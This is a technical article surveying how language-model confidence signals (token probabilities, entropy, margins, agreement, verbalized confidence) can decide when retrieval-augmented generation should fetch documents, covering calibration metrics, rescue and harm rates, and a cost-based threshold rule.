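# Combining confidence signals to decide when a language model needs retrieval

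## Retrieval, knowledge gaps and confidence scores

A large language model is a program that continues text, and training on a very large body of writing enables it to answer many factual questions without outside help. These are called closed-book answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to the question and passes them to the model along with the question. Many systems do this for every question, while adaptive retrieval systems decide for each question whether to fetch documents. To decide, they need some sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Most use the model's own confidence, measured for instance by the probability of its words or the agreement between repeated answers.

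### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" should get the highest probability as the next token, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

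The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give an answer with a probability of about 0.68. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number that is at most one, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, regardless of quality. The product also measures how likely the text is, and only indirectly whether it is true, so a falsehood that appears often in the training data can get a high probability.

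A language model turns its input into probabilities through hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each position in the text. Each layer adds to these numbers, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A last step converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. The hidden states may contain more information than the chosen token reveals, so some researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to extract it.

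### How retrieval adds documents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The retriever also turns the question into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors match it best. The system then joins these passages to the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Vectors can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the question, but *AB-RAG* (2026) points out that the result depends heavily on the quality of the model that makes the vectors.

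Lewis and colleagues trained the language model and part of the retriever together. Many later systems leave the language model unchanged and put retrieved passages in its prompt. In either design, an operator can replace the document index when facts change, without retraining the model. The model can still answer some questions from what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a test set built from Google searches, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer.

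### Why retrieving every time is not always best

Retrieval makes a language model slower to answer. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) estimated from timed runs that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, takes about 107 milliseconds to answer a trivia question without retrieval, 132 with one Wikipedia passage, and 201 with five.

Retrieval can also lower accuracy. It rescues an answer that the model would get wrong without it, and harms one that the model would otherwise get right. The change in accuracy is the share of answers rescued minus the share harmed, so a modest overall gain can hide many harms. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 one retrieved paragraph per question. Retrieval rescued 17% of the answers and harmed 10%. Poor passages caused most of the harms. The retrieved paragraph contained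 the right answer for 88% of the rescued questions but only 14% of the harmed ones.

The same pattern appears in models newer than GPT-3. Dong and colleagues tested the same trivia questions with two document sources. One was a small pool of passages supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where the search is much harder. The figures below are percentages of all questions, with five passages per question.

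| Model and source | Right, closed-book | Right, with passages | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, small pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |

Retrieving from Wikipedia barely changed the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model, but more than a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong. The larger model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, and retrieval lowered its overall accuracy.

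Passages do this damage because models tend to follow whatever text they receive. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) replaced the right answer in documents with "Tom" and counted how often a model given these documents abandoned a correct answer it had given without them. The three models they tested relied heavily on both the original and the altered documents, but less so when they had claimed to be certain.

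Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, sampled 30 answers to each question before and after adding Google results. They found that the harm from retrieval was concentrated on questions the model already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. This is partly because accuracy that starts at 100% can only stay there or fall. The finding is still a reason to skip retrieval for such questions, if a system can identify them.

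Mallen and colleagues built an early system of this kind. It retrieved only when the popularity of the question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, fell below a threshold. Their best version answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any system that treated all questions alike. However, a subject's popularity is the same for every model, even though two models can differ in what they have learned about it. A gate based on confidence instead retrieves when a score from the model itself falls below a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the purpose as avoiding the delay and cost of needless searches and directing effort to missing knowledge.

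### What counts as a knowledge gap

A knowledge gap is a question the model cannot answer correctly from what it learned in training. Because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another, the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) sets a probability threshold for the right answer. The model lacks the knowledge if no wording raises the answer's probability above the threshold. If only some wordings do, the model has the knowledge, but some prompts fail to elicit it.

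Because researchers cannot try every wording of a question, they often collect one closed-book answer per question and treat a wrong answer as a knowledge gap. This method can report a gap where another phrasing would have produced the right answer. It can also miss a gap when the model guesses correctly, and a random guess on a multiple-choice test with ten options is right one time in ten.

Ambiguous questions are a separate problem because more knowledge would not help. "Who won the final?" has no single answer until someone names the competition and the year. To study how ambiguity affects confidence, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?*. Each set had a question with one right answer, a version that accepted any of several answers, and a version without the context needed to answer it. When that context was missing, the five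 models they tested almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one reading and answered, typically with more apparent confidence than in their ordinary wrong answers.

By contrast, confidence was lower on questions with several good answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each gets only 1/N, so the model looks unsure even if it knows them all. A model can therefore have low confidence without a knowledge gap, or high confidence on an ambiguous question. Retrieval suits a knowledge gap and a request for clarification suits an ambiguous question, but a question with several good answers needs neither.

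A model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, and developers rarely retrain a released model, so some of the facts it learned become outdated. The *Knowledge Boundary* survey counts outdated facts among the things a model does not know. For a confidence score, however, they differ from facts the model never learned, because the model did learn an answer that used to be right. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, an older Llama model answered Wolf, although Shapiro had already succeeded him. This example comes from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which compiles 3,511 dated questions about offices and ownership that change over time.

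Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency could barely tell changed facts from unchanged ones, scoring between 0.49 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained on hidden states to detect changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93. The hidden states therefore contain information about change that the usual confidence scores do not reflect. Retrieval could correct many outdated answers, but a gate that relies on confidence alone can barely identify them.

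### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge a confidence score by its ranking and its calibration. A score ranks answers well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often someone would win a bet that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. For example, if three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score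 with no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking as well. Discard answers one at a time, least confident first, and plot the average quality of those that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and an ideal one:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

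If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the ideal order discards those 20 first. A score has a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 1 if its order matches the ideal, and 0 if it does no better than a random order. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call a score with a negative PRR "perverse" because it assigns more uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones.

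Unlike plain AUROC, PRR also works where answers earn partial credit, but its values depend on how much of the curve a paper uses. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) stops after discarding half the cases, while Goloburda and colleagues stop after three quarters, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Figures within the Goloburda study can be compared. There, the best of 16 methods averaged a PRR of 0.644 on questions with one right answer, and the best on questions with several right answers averaged only 0.429.

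For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and six are right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. If it gives ten more at 0.5 confidence and five are right, that bin has no gap, and the expected calibration error (ECE) over all twenty answers is 0.15. A lower ECE means that confidence matches accuracy more closely.

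A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a score that gives every right answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.90 has an AUROC of 1, because a threshold between the two values separates right answers from wrong ones. Yet an answer scored 0.90 is never right. If half the answers are wrong, the ECE is 0.475 when the two values fall in separate bins and 0.425 when they share one. Only the binning causes that difference, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

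Confidence scores can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score, so a gate can't use the score to decide which questions need retrieval.

In real systems, calibration can also improve without changing retrieval decisions. When Dong and colleagues converted their raw confidence scores into estimated probabilities of being right, ECE fell sharply, but the order of the scores stayed the same. Every retrieval decision also stayed the same in all 50 combinations of setting and score that they checked.

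The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's confidence "well calibrated" on medical exam questions because its AUROC is between 0.78 and 0.89. Those figures are evidence that the scores are good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but they don't show whether answers scored at 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. The paper does later distinguish scores that are too high or too low from scores that don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

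*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) lists two "calibration metrics", but one of them tracks the error rate as a system discards its least confident answers, so it measures ranking rather than calibration. In the paper's results, a correction step cut ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but barely changed the ranking measure, which went from 0.079 to 0.076.

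### One score or several

All these measures apply to any score, whatever its source, and scores can describe units of very different sizes. *Confidence as Control* (Li, Zhou and colleagues), a survey of how systems use confidence, includes tokens, spans of text, claims and whole responses among the possible units. A score can also describe the meaning that repeated answers share, or the question itself before any answer exists. Each of these is a level. Most methods act on a single number, although the survey's framework allows several at once. Can confidence scores from different levels together reveal a knowledge gap that one score misses?

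## What a retrieval decision needs from a confidence score

Whether several confidence scores work better than one depends on what they are supposed to predict. Low confidence could be a sign that a particular answer is wrong, that the model does not know the fact, or that retrieved documents would improve the answer. These are different conditions, and only the last is a reason to retrieve.

### Three prediction targets

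The narrowest target for a confidence score is whether a particular answer is right. *When to Trust Context* (2025) measures confidence in this sense, as the average log-probability of the tokens in a single answer. It separates this confidence from how often the model recalls the fact when it answers the same question many times. The two can differ, since a model may be confident in a wrong answer to a question it almost never gets right, or unsure of an answer it usually gets right.

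The second target is whether the model can answer the question at all, and how often it recalls the fact helps indicate this. If eight of ten sampled answers name the right city but the one shown to the user does not, the error isn't due to a knowledge gap. Another attempt might correct it without retrieving any documents.

The third target is the gain from retrieval. Let Y₀ be 1 if the closed-book answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Yₖ be the same for the answer after reading k passages. The gain on a question is

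D = Yₖ − Y₀

The gain from retrieval on a question is +1 if retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue), −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one (a harm), and 0 if the model is right both with and without retrieval or wrong both times.

Suppose a user asks when a small-town library opened. The model never learned the date, and no document in the collection gives it. A perfect detector of wrong closed-book answers or of knowledge gaps would trigger retrieval, even though retrieval would not improve the answer.

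Retrieval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when the passage is on the right subject. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" Without documents, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It answered incorrectly when given a passage about him that mentioned his record six awards but left out his name.

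In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often search fails to help a model that needs it. They distinguish need, whether a model falls short on its own, from utility, how much a tool such as web search changes its score. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 entities and sorted the descriptions into low, middle and high bands by factuality score. The model needed help on 350 entities, and search moved 44% of those descriptions to a higher band. Search also moved 32% of the 150 descriptions already in the high band to a lower one.

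Need limits utility, because a model that already answers perfectly can't gain from retrieval. This is the argument for using confidence as a stand-in for utility. Need is also easier to estimate, since it depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on hidden states to predict need and utility. Their need classifiers were generally more accurate than the models' own judgments, but their utility classifiers were unreliable.

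Confidence scores are therefore a weaker guide to gain than to answer quality. Tian and colleagues scored the answers that Llama-3-8B gave after reading two passages. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Confidence correlated with answer quality at 0.26 to 0.30, depending on the search method, but with gain at only 0.14 to 0.15. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) found a similar pattern with verbalized confidence stated before retrieval. In three commercial models, it correlated with final answer quality at 0.28 to 0.31, and low confidence correlated with gain at 0.13 to 0.17.

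A confidence score can separate correct answers from incorrect ones very well even where retrieval helps little. On one set of medical questions, She et al. measured an AUROC of 0.89 for correctness, but retrieving for every question lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

### The cost rule

A system should retrieve when the expected gain, given the score s, is larger than the cost:

E[D | s] > cost

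The left side is the average gain over questions with that score. The cost has to be in the same unit, a fraction of a right answer. *ToolGate* (2026) treats the decision as a value-of-information problem and credits the idea to Howard (1966).

Comparing the cost of a search with the gain in right answers requires deciding what a right answer is worth. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) uses the example of tokens at $1 per million and 20 cents for each additional right answer. In one of its tests, allowing an AI agent to search raised its average use from 1,069 tokens per question to 6,829. The extra 5,760 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, or 2.9% of the value of a right answer, so a search that uses that many is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2.9 percentage points. The average rise was 4.2 points, so searching every time would pay on average, though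 not on every question.

The computation used to obtain a confidence score affects whether the gate is worth running, but not its decision on a given question, because any probe call has already run by then. Ning and colleagues tested a rule that generates two answers without further search and searches only if they disagree. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but generating the two answers used 2,210. The net saving of 1,241 tokens was worth about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at the prices above, while the rule reduced accuracy by 1.9 points.

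The cost rule requires an estimate of the gain from retrieval, but a gate has only a confidence score. If the expected gain falls as confidence rises, it equals the cost at a single confidence level, and retrieving whenever confidence is below that level gives the same decisions as the rule. Sah and colleagues state this condition and say they neither assume nor prove that it holds perfectly.

Splitting the gain into rescues and harms shows why the condition is plausible. Let p be the probability that the closed-book answer is right, r the share of wrong answers that retrieval rescues, and h the share of right answers that it harms. Then

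expected gain = (1 − p) × r − p × h

If r and h are the same at every level of confidence, the expected gain falls in a straight line as p rises. Rearranging the cost rule gives the threshold: retrieve when

p < (r − cost) / (r + h)

The table applies this formula, with the cost set to zero, to the rescue and harm rates that Dong and colleagues measured on trivia questions with five passages.

| Model and source | Wrong answers rescued (r) | Right answers harmed (h) | Retrieve if p is below |
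|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, small pool | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

A cost of 0.03 would lower the middle threshold from 0.57 to 0.51. The first two rows use the same model and questions, so their closed-book confidence scores are identical. Only the difference in documents moves the threshold from 0.91 to 0.57, so the right threshold depends on the document source as well as the model.

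In practice, r and h probably vary with confidence. If the model is least confident about obscure facts that the collection also lacks, r is low for the questions where a gate is most likely to retrieve. The gain may then be highest at middling confidence, and no single threshold would match the cost rule. When the model is confident in a misconception, the gate makes the opposite error and skips retrieval even though a document would have corrected the answer.

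The evidence modestly supports the condition. Sah and colleagues compared answers with and without retrieval in 8,837 cases. Retrieval improved the answer in 35% of them, and low confidence identified those cases with an AUROC of 0.63. That is better than chance, but a threshold on such a score will often lead to a different decision than the cost rule.

An alternative is to predict the gain directly. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained models to do this and retrieved whenever the predicted gain was positive. How well the predictions worked depended on how much the predictor could see:

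- Formulas that used only the question's words and statistics about the document collection had correlations of roughly 0 to 0.1 with the actual gain.
- A predictor that read the language model's hidden states, with and without the retrieved passages, reached 0.35 to 0.61.
- A predictor that saw the passages and both finished answers reached up to 0.89.

The two better predictors need the passages, so they can prevent harms only after the search has run. The simple formulas work before retrieval but contain no information about what the model knows. Confidence is useful in a gate because it is available before any search and reflects the model's knowledge, although it contains no information about the documents.

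Direct prediction also needs special data. *ToolGate* points out that a single run shows what happened either with the tool call or without it. To measure gains, an operator has to run a sample of questions both ways and check the answers.

### What a gate gains over random retrieval

A gate that retrieves for 40% of questions should at least do better than retrieving for a random 40%. Dong and colleagues derive exactly how much better it does. Let Z be 1 for the questions the gate selects for retrieval and 0 for the rest. Each selected question adds its gain to the closed-book accuracy, so

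accuracy of the gate = E[Y₀] + E[Z × D]

Random selection ignores the gain. At the same retrieval rate, its expected accuracy is

accuracy of random retrieval = E[Y₀] + E[Z] × E[D]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the definition of a covariance:

advantage of the gate = E[Z × D] − E[Z] × E[D] = Cov(Z, D)

The covariance is positive when the selected questions gain more from retrieval than questions in general do. For example, suppose retrieval would rescue 20 of 100 answers and harm 10, for an average gain of 0.10. A gate selects 40 questions, including 16 of the rescues and 3 of the harms, and so adds 13 right answers. A random 40 would add 4 on average. The gate's advantage is 9 right answers per 100 questions, which equals the covariance, 0.13 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.09.

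Correctness affects this formula only through the gain. Even if a gate selects only real knowledge gaps, retrieval brings no gain for those the documents cannot fill. At a given retrieval rate, each of these retrievals takes the place of one that could have corrected a wrong answer.

A gate can beat random retrieval and still do worse than a fixed policy. To beat always retrieving, it must skip questions on which retrieval does more harm than good on average. In the example, the 60 skipped questions contain 4 rescues and 7 harms, so skipping them yields a net gain of 3 right answers. If they had contained 4 rescues and 2 harms, the gate would still have beaten random retrieval but done worse than always retrieving.

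The score therefore has to rank questions by how much retrieval would improve the answer. Dong and colleagues tested this for the first retrieved passage, using only the questions where that passage changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Low closed-book confidence distinguished the corrected answers from the newly wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74.

### The most any gate could gain

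A second result sets a ceiling. Suppose a system could retrieve as often as it liked and always knew in advance which of the two answers would be right. It would answer correctly whenever at least one of them was right. Its accuracy can be counted from either side:

best possible accuracy = closed-book accuracy + rescue rate

best possible accuracy = accuracy with retrieval + harm rate

Here both rates are shares of all questions, unlike r and h above. The better fixed policy is whichever of "never retrieve" and "always retrieve" has the higher accuracy. Subtracting that accuracy leaves the smaller of the two rates:

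headroom = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

In Dong and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions with Wikipedia passages, the first count gives 0.541 + 0.147 = 0.688 and the second gives 0.555 + 0.132 = 0.687, which differ only because of rounding. Always retrieving is the better fixed policy here. A perfect gate would beat it by 0.132, the harm rate, by skipping retrieval for the 13.2% of questions where the passages turn a right answer into a wrong one.

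This headroom is more than nine times the 0.014 gain in accuracy from always retrieving rather than answering closed-book. With the small pool of passages, where harms are rare, even a perfect gate could improve on always retrieving by at most 0.037. For the larger Qwen3-32B with Wikipedia passages, harms outnumber rescues, so the better fixed policy is never to retrieve, and the headroom is the rescue rate, 0.092.

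No real gate has this foresight, so the headroom shows whether a gate is worth trying but is a poor guide to how well it will perform. In the Wikipedia example above, confidence gates captured well under half of the headroom. Where answers vary from run to run, the gain measured from a single pair of runs also depends on luck. When Ning and colleagues asked for the birthplace of Leonard Nathan, one of four answers was right without further search, and all four were right with it. The estimated gain is 0.75, but one pair of runs could show a gain of 1 or 0.

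The ceiling also assumes that the system can retrieve for every question. When a tighter limit rules that out, a gate can help by giving the available retrievals to the questions that gain most from them. Dong and colleagues call this rationing, and it can help even when retrieval does almost no harm. At an average limit of half a passage per question, the measured advantage of their gates exceeded the headroom in 11 of 22 settings.

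### When calibration matters

A gate with a tuned threshold uses only the order of the scores. To choose the threshold, a developer tries several on questions with known answers and keeps the best. Dong and colleagues placed 41 candidate thresholds at quantiles of the scores, so that a given share of the questions scored below each one. If recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order, the quantiles move with the scores and the same questions stay below each threshold.

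This is why recalibration changed none of Dong and colleagues' retrieval decisions, even though it cut the ECE for Qwen3-8B from 0.334 to 0.061 on the trivia questions and from 0.646 to 0.031 on Natural Questions. Calibration also doesn't matter when a system retrieves for a fixed share of questions, such as the 20% it is least confident about.

Some corrections can change the order of confidence scores, and therefore their AUROC. In one study, a correction that adjusted scores by rank left the AUROC at 0.891 on a set of medical questions. Another weighted the scores by how closely each question resembled those in a different exam, and the AUROC fell to 0.160.

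A rule that compares a probability with a fixed threshold needs calibrated scores. The thresholds in the table above came from rescue and harm rates, and they apply to p, the actual chance that the answer is right. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.8 are right only half the time. With Qwen3-8B and Wikipedia, a gate that retrieves below 0.57 would skip retrieval for these questions, even though the expected gain from retrieving at p = 0.5 is about 0.04.

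Calibration for correctness still leaves the gain to be estimated. Ning and colleagues measured how little it can help with that. They had a model forecast its chance of success with and without further search, then corrected the forecasts using results from 120 earlier questions. To judge the forecasts they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It splits into three parts:

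Brier score = (error in level)² + ¼ × (error in gain)² + unavoidable variance

The level is the average of the probabilities of success with and without search, and the gain is the difference between them. On 1,632 new questions, the corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.180, against 0.215 for predicting the historical averages. A better estimate of the level accounted for 99.9% of that improvement. The corrected forecasts were much better at identifying hard questions, but no better at identifying questions where search would help. Even with larger training sets, of up to 1,100 questions, the best predictor explained less than 1% of the variation in gain.

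Calibration also matters when a developer reuses one model's threshold for another. Sah and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each of their three models.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Exact-match accuracy | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.9 |

Exact match marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently, so it overstates the gap between confidence and accuracy. But the models do use the confidence scale differently. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had the same threshold, which triggered retrieval unless the model reported complete certainty. On the trivia questions, this meant retrieving for 96% of GPT-5.5's questions and 19% of Gemini's.

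If two models' scores were calibrated, a score of 0.9 would mean the same chance of being right for each. A shared threshold requires this, but calibration alone isn't enough, because the models can also differ in how often retrieved documents correct their wrong answers or make them get right ones wrong. A developer who switches models can calibrate the new model's scores and measure those rates again, or skip calibration and tune a new threshold on questions with known answers.

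## Confidence in tokens, phrases and whole answers

The confidence scores that require the least computation come from a single closed-book answer. They use probabilities the model already computes while generating the answer, so they require neither repeated answers nor a follow-up question about how sure the model is. The scores cover different amounts of text, from one token to the whole answer.

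### Scores for a single token

The simplest score is the probability of the token that the model chose. It ignores how the remaining probability spreads over other tokens. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

entropy = −sum over all tokens of (probability × log probability)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, so a small margin means the second token was almost as likely as the first.

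These scores can disagree. In both invented cases below, the chosen token has a probability of 0.50.

| Other tokens | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.48 and one at 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Fifty at 0.01 each | 2.65 | 0.49 |

By entropy, the model is much less certain in the second case. By the margin, it is less certain in the first.

In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) compared the two as ways to decide when to retrieve. Their system has the model draft 20 tokens without documents, averages the tokens' uncertainty scores and retrieves if the average is above a threshold. They measure each token's margin g on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and turn it into an uncertainty of exp(−g/3). A draft with one very doubtful token therefore gets a higher average uncertainty than a draft with the same average margin spread evenly. For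 example, margins of 0 and 6 give an average uncertainty of 0.57, while two margins of 3 give 0.37.

Wang and colleagues recommend the margin because instruction-tuned models put most of the probability on one token, which keeps entropy within a narrow range. Their accuracy figures support the recommendation only weakly. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, an entropy gate and a margin gate both answered 39.6% of questions correctly, but the entropy gate retrieved for 5% of questions and the margin gate for 30%. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, both gates retrieved for 12% of questions, and the margin gate's accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher.

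Operators who use a model through a vendor's interface may not see the full distribution. Some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, can return log-probabilities, but according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), entropy calculated from such partial data is probably slightly too low.

### From tokens to a whole answer

A gate needs one number per answer, so it has to summarize the token scores. Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.99, and the third token names the answer. The table shows four summaries for this answer and for a longer one with sixteen more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

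| Summary | 4 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The geometric mean is the product of the token probabilities raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. Its logarithm is the average log-probability per token, also called the length-normalized log-probability. Perplexity, another common measure, is one divided by the geometric mean, so it gives the same confidence ranking, with lower perplexity meaning higher confidence.

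With a threshold of 0.9 on the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a gate would retrieve for the short answer but not for the long one, even though the doubtful token has the same probability in both. Averaging hides a short error inside fluent text. The product of the probabilities avoids this but penalizes long answers.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on translations, where quality hardly depended on length. Longer translations looked less certain by the product and more certain by perplexity and average entropy. The paper's correction fits a straight line that predicts score from length, then subtracts the prediction from each score. Where longer answers really are worse, as with multi-step arithmetic, the correction also needs some graded answers to restore the real trend.

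For short answers, the choice between the product and the geometric mean may matter little. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried both as part of a larger score on five sets of questions about images, and the AUROC never differed by more than 0.01. It recommends the product for short answers and the geometric mean for long ones.

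Researchers disagree about whether to normalize for length. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) derives the raw probability of the most likely answer from uncertainty theory. *UMAS* (2026), which scores systems of several cooperating models, also found that normalizing lowered its AUROC. But in those tests, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length. The raw product of token probabilities depends on length, so some of its advantage may come from length.

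*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes another option, TokenSAR, which removes each token in turn and gives more weight to those whose removal changes the meaning most.

The minimum is the probability of the least certain token, so more confident tokens can't mask it. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested these summaries on code written by five models in three programming languages. The minimum ranked correct programs better than the geometric mean did in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the minimum had an AUROC of 0.76 and the geometric mean 0.58. This advantage may not carry over to prose, because one wrong token can break a program but an unusual word in a sentence is often harmless. The minimum also tends to penalize longer answers,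 because each added token can lower it but never raise it.

Entropy can be summarized in the same ways. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested both mean and maximum entropy as signals for retrieval.

### Retrieving in the middle of an answer

Two early systems used token scores while the model was still writing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which works one sentence at a time:

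1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieving anything for it.
2. If every token's probability reaches a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. If any token falls short, the system turns the draft into a search query.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents.

If the draft wrongly states that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, using it as the search query may return misleading pages. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query, or has a model write a question about them, such as which university Biden attended. The design assumes that a low probability often indicates missing knowledge.

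The same threshold applies to every token in FLARE, including words like "the". Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, multiply three quantities instead:

token score = entropy × highest attention from later tokens × content

Attention is the weight that the model gives an earlier token when it processes a later one, so the second factor estimates how much the rest of the text depends on the token. Content is 0 for very common words and 1 for all others. When a token's score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off there. It builds a query from the earlier words that the model weighted most heavily when processing that token, and the model then continues the answer using the retrieved documents.

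Both papers report results at least competitive with simpler retrieval schedules. However, *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that such systems can retrieve only after uncertainty appears in the text, so the user has to wait mid-answer for the search.

### First-token confidence

On a short factual question, the first token of the answer often commits the model to a particular name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only that position. They skip punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at the first remaining position and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If H is the entropy of those probabilities, then

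first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, H is 0.69 and the score is still 0.85, so the score isn't a probability of being right.

Gabriel and Wang compared this score with agreement between sampled answers, which takes much more computation. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. For each question, each model gave one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then ten more by random sampling. A separate language model grouped the answers by meaning, and the agreement score was the share of the ten samples that matched the first answer. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

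| Test set | First-token confidence | Agreement in meaning | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Both | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

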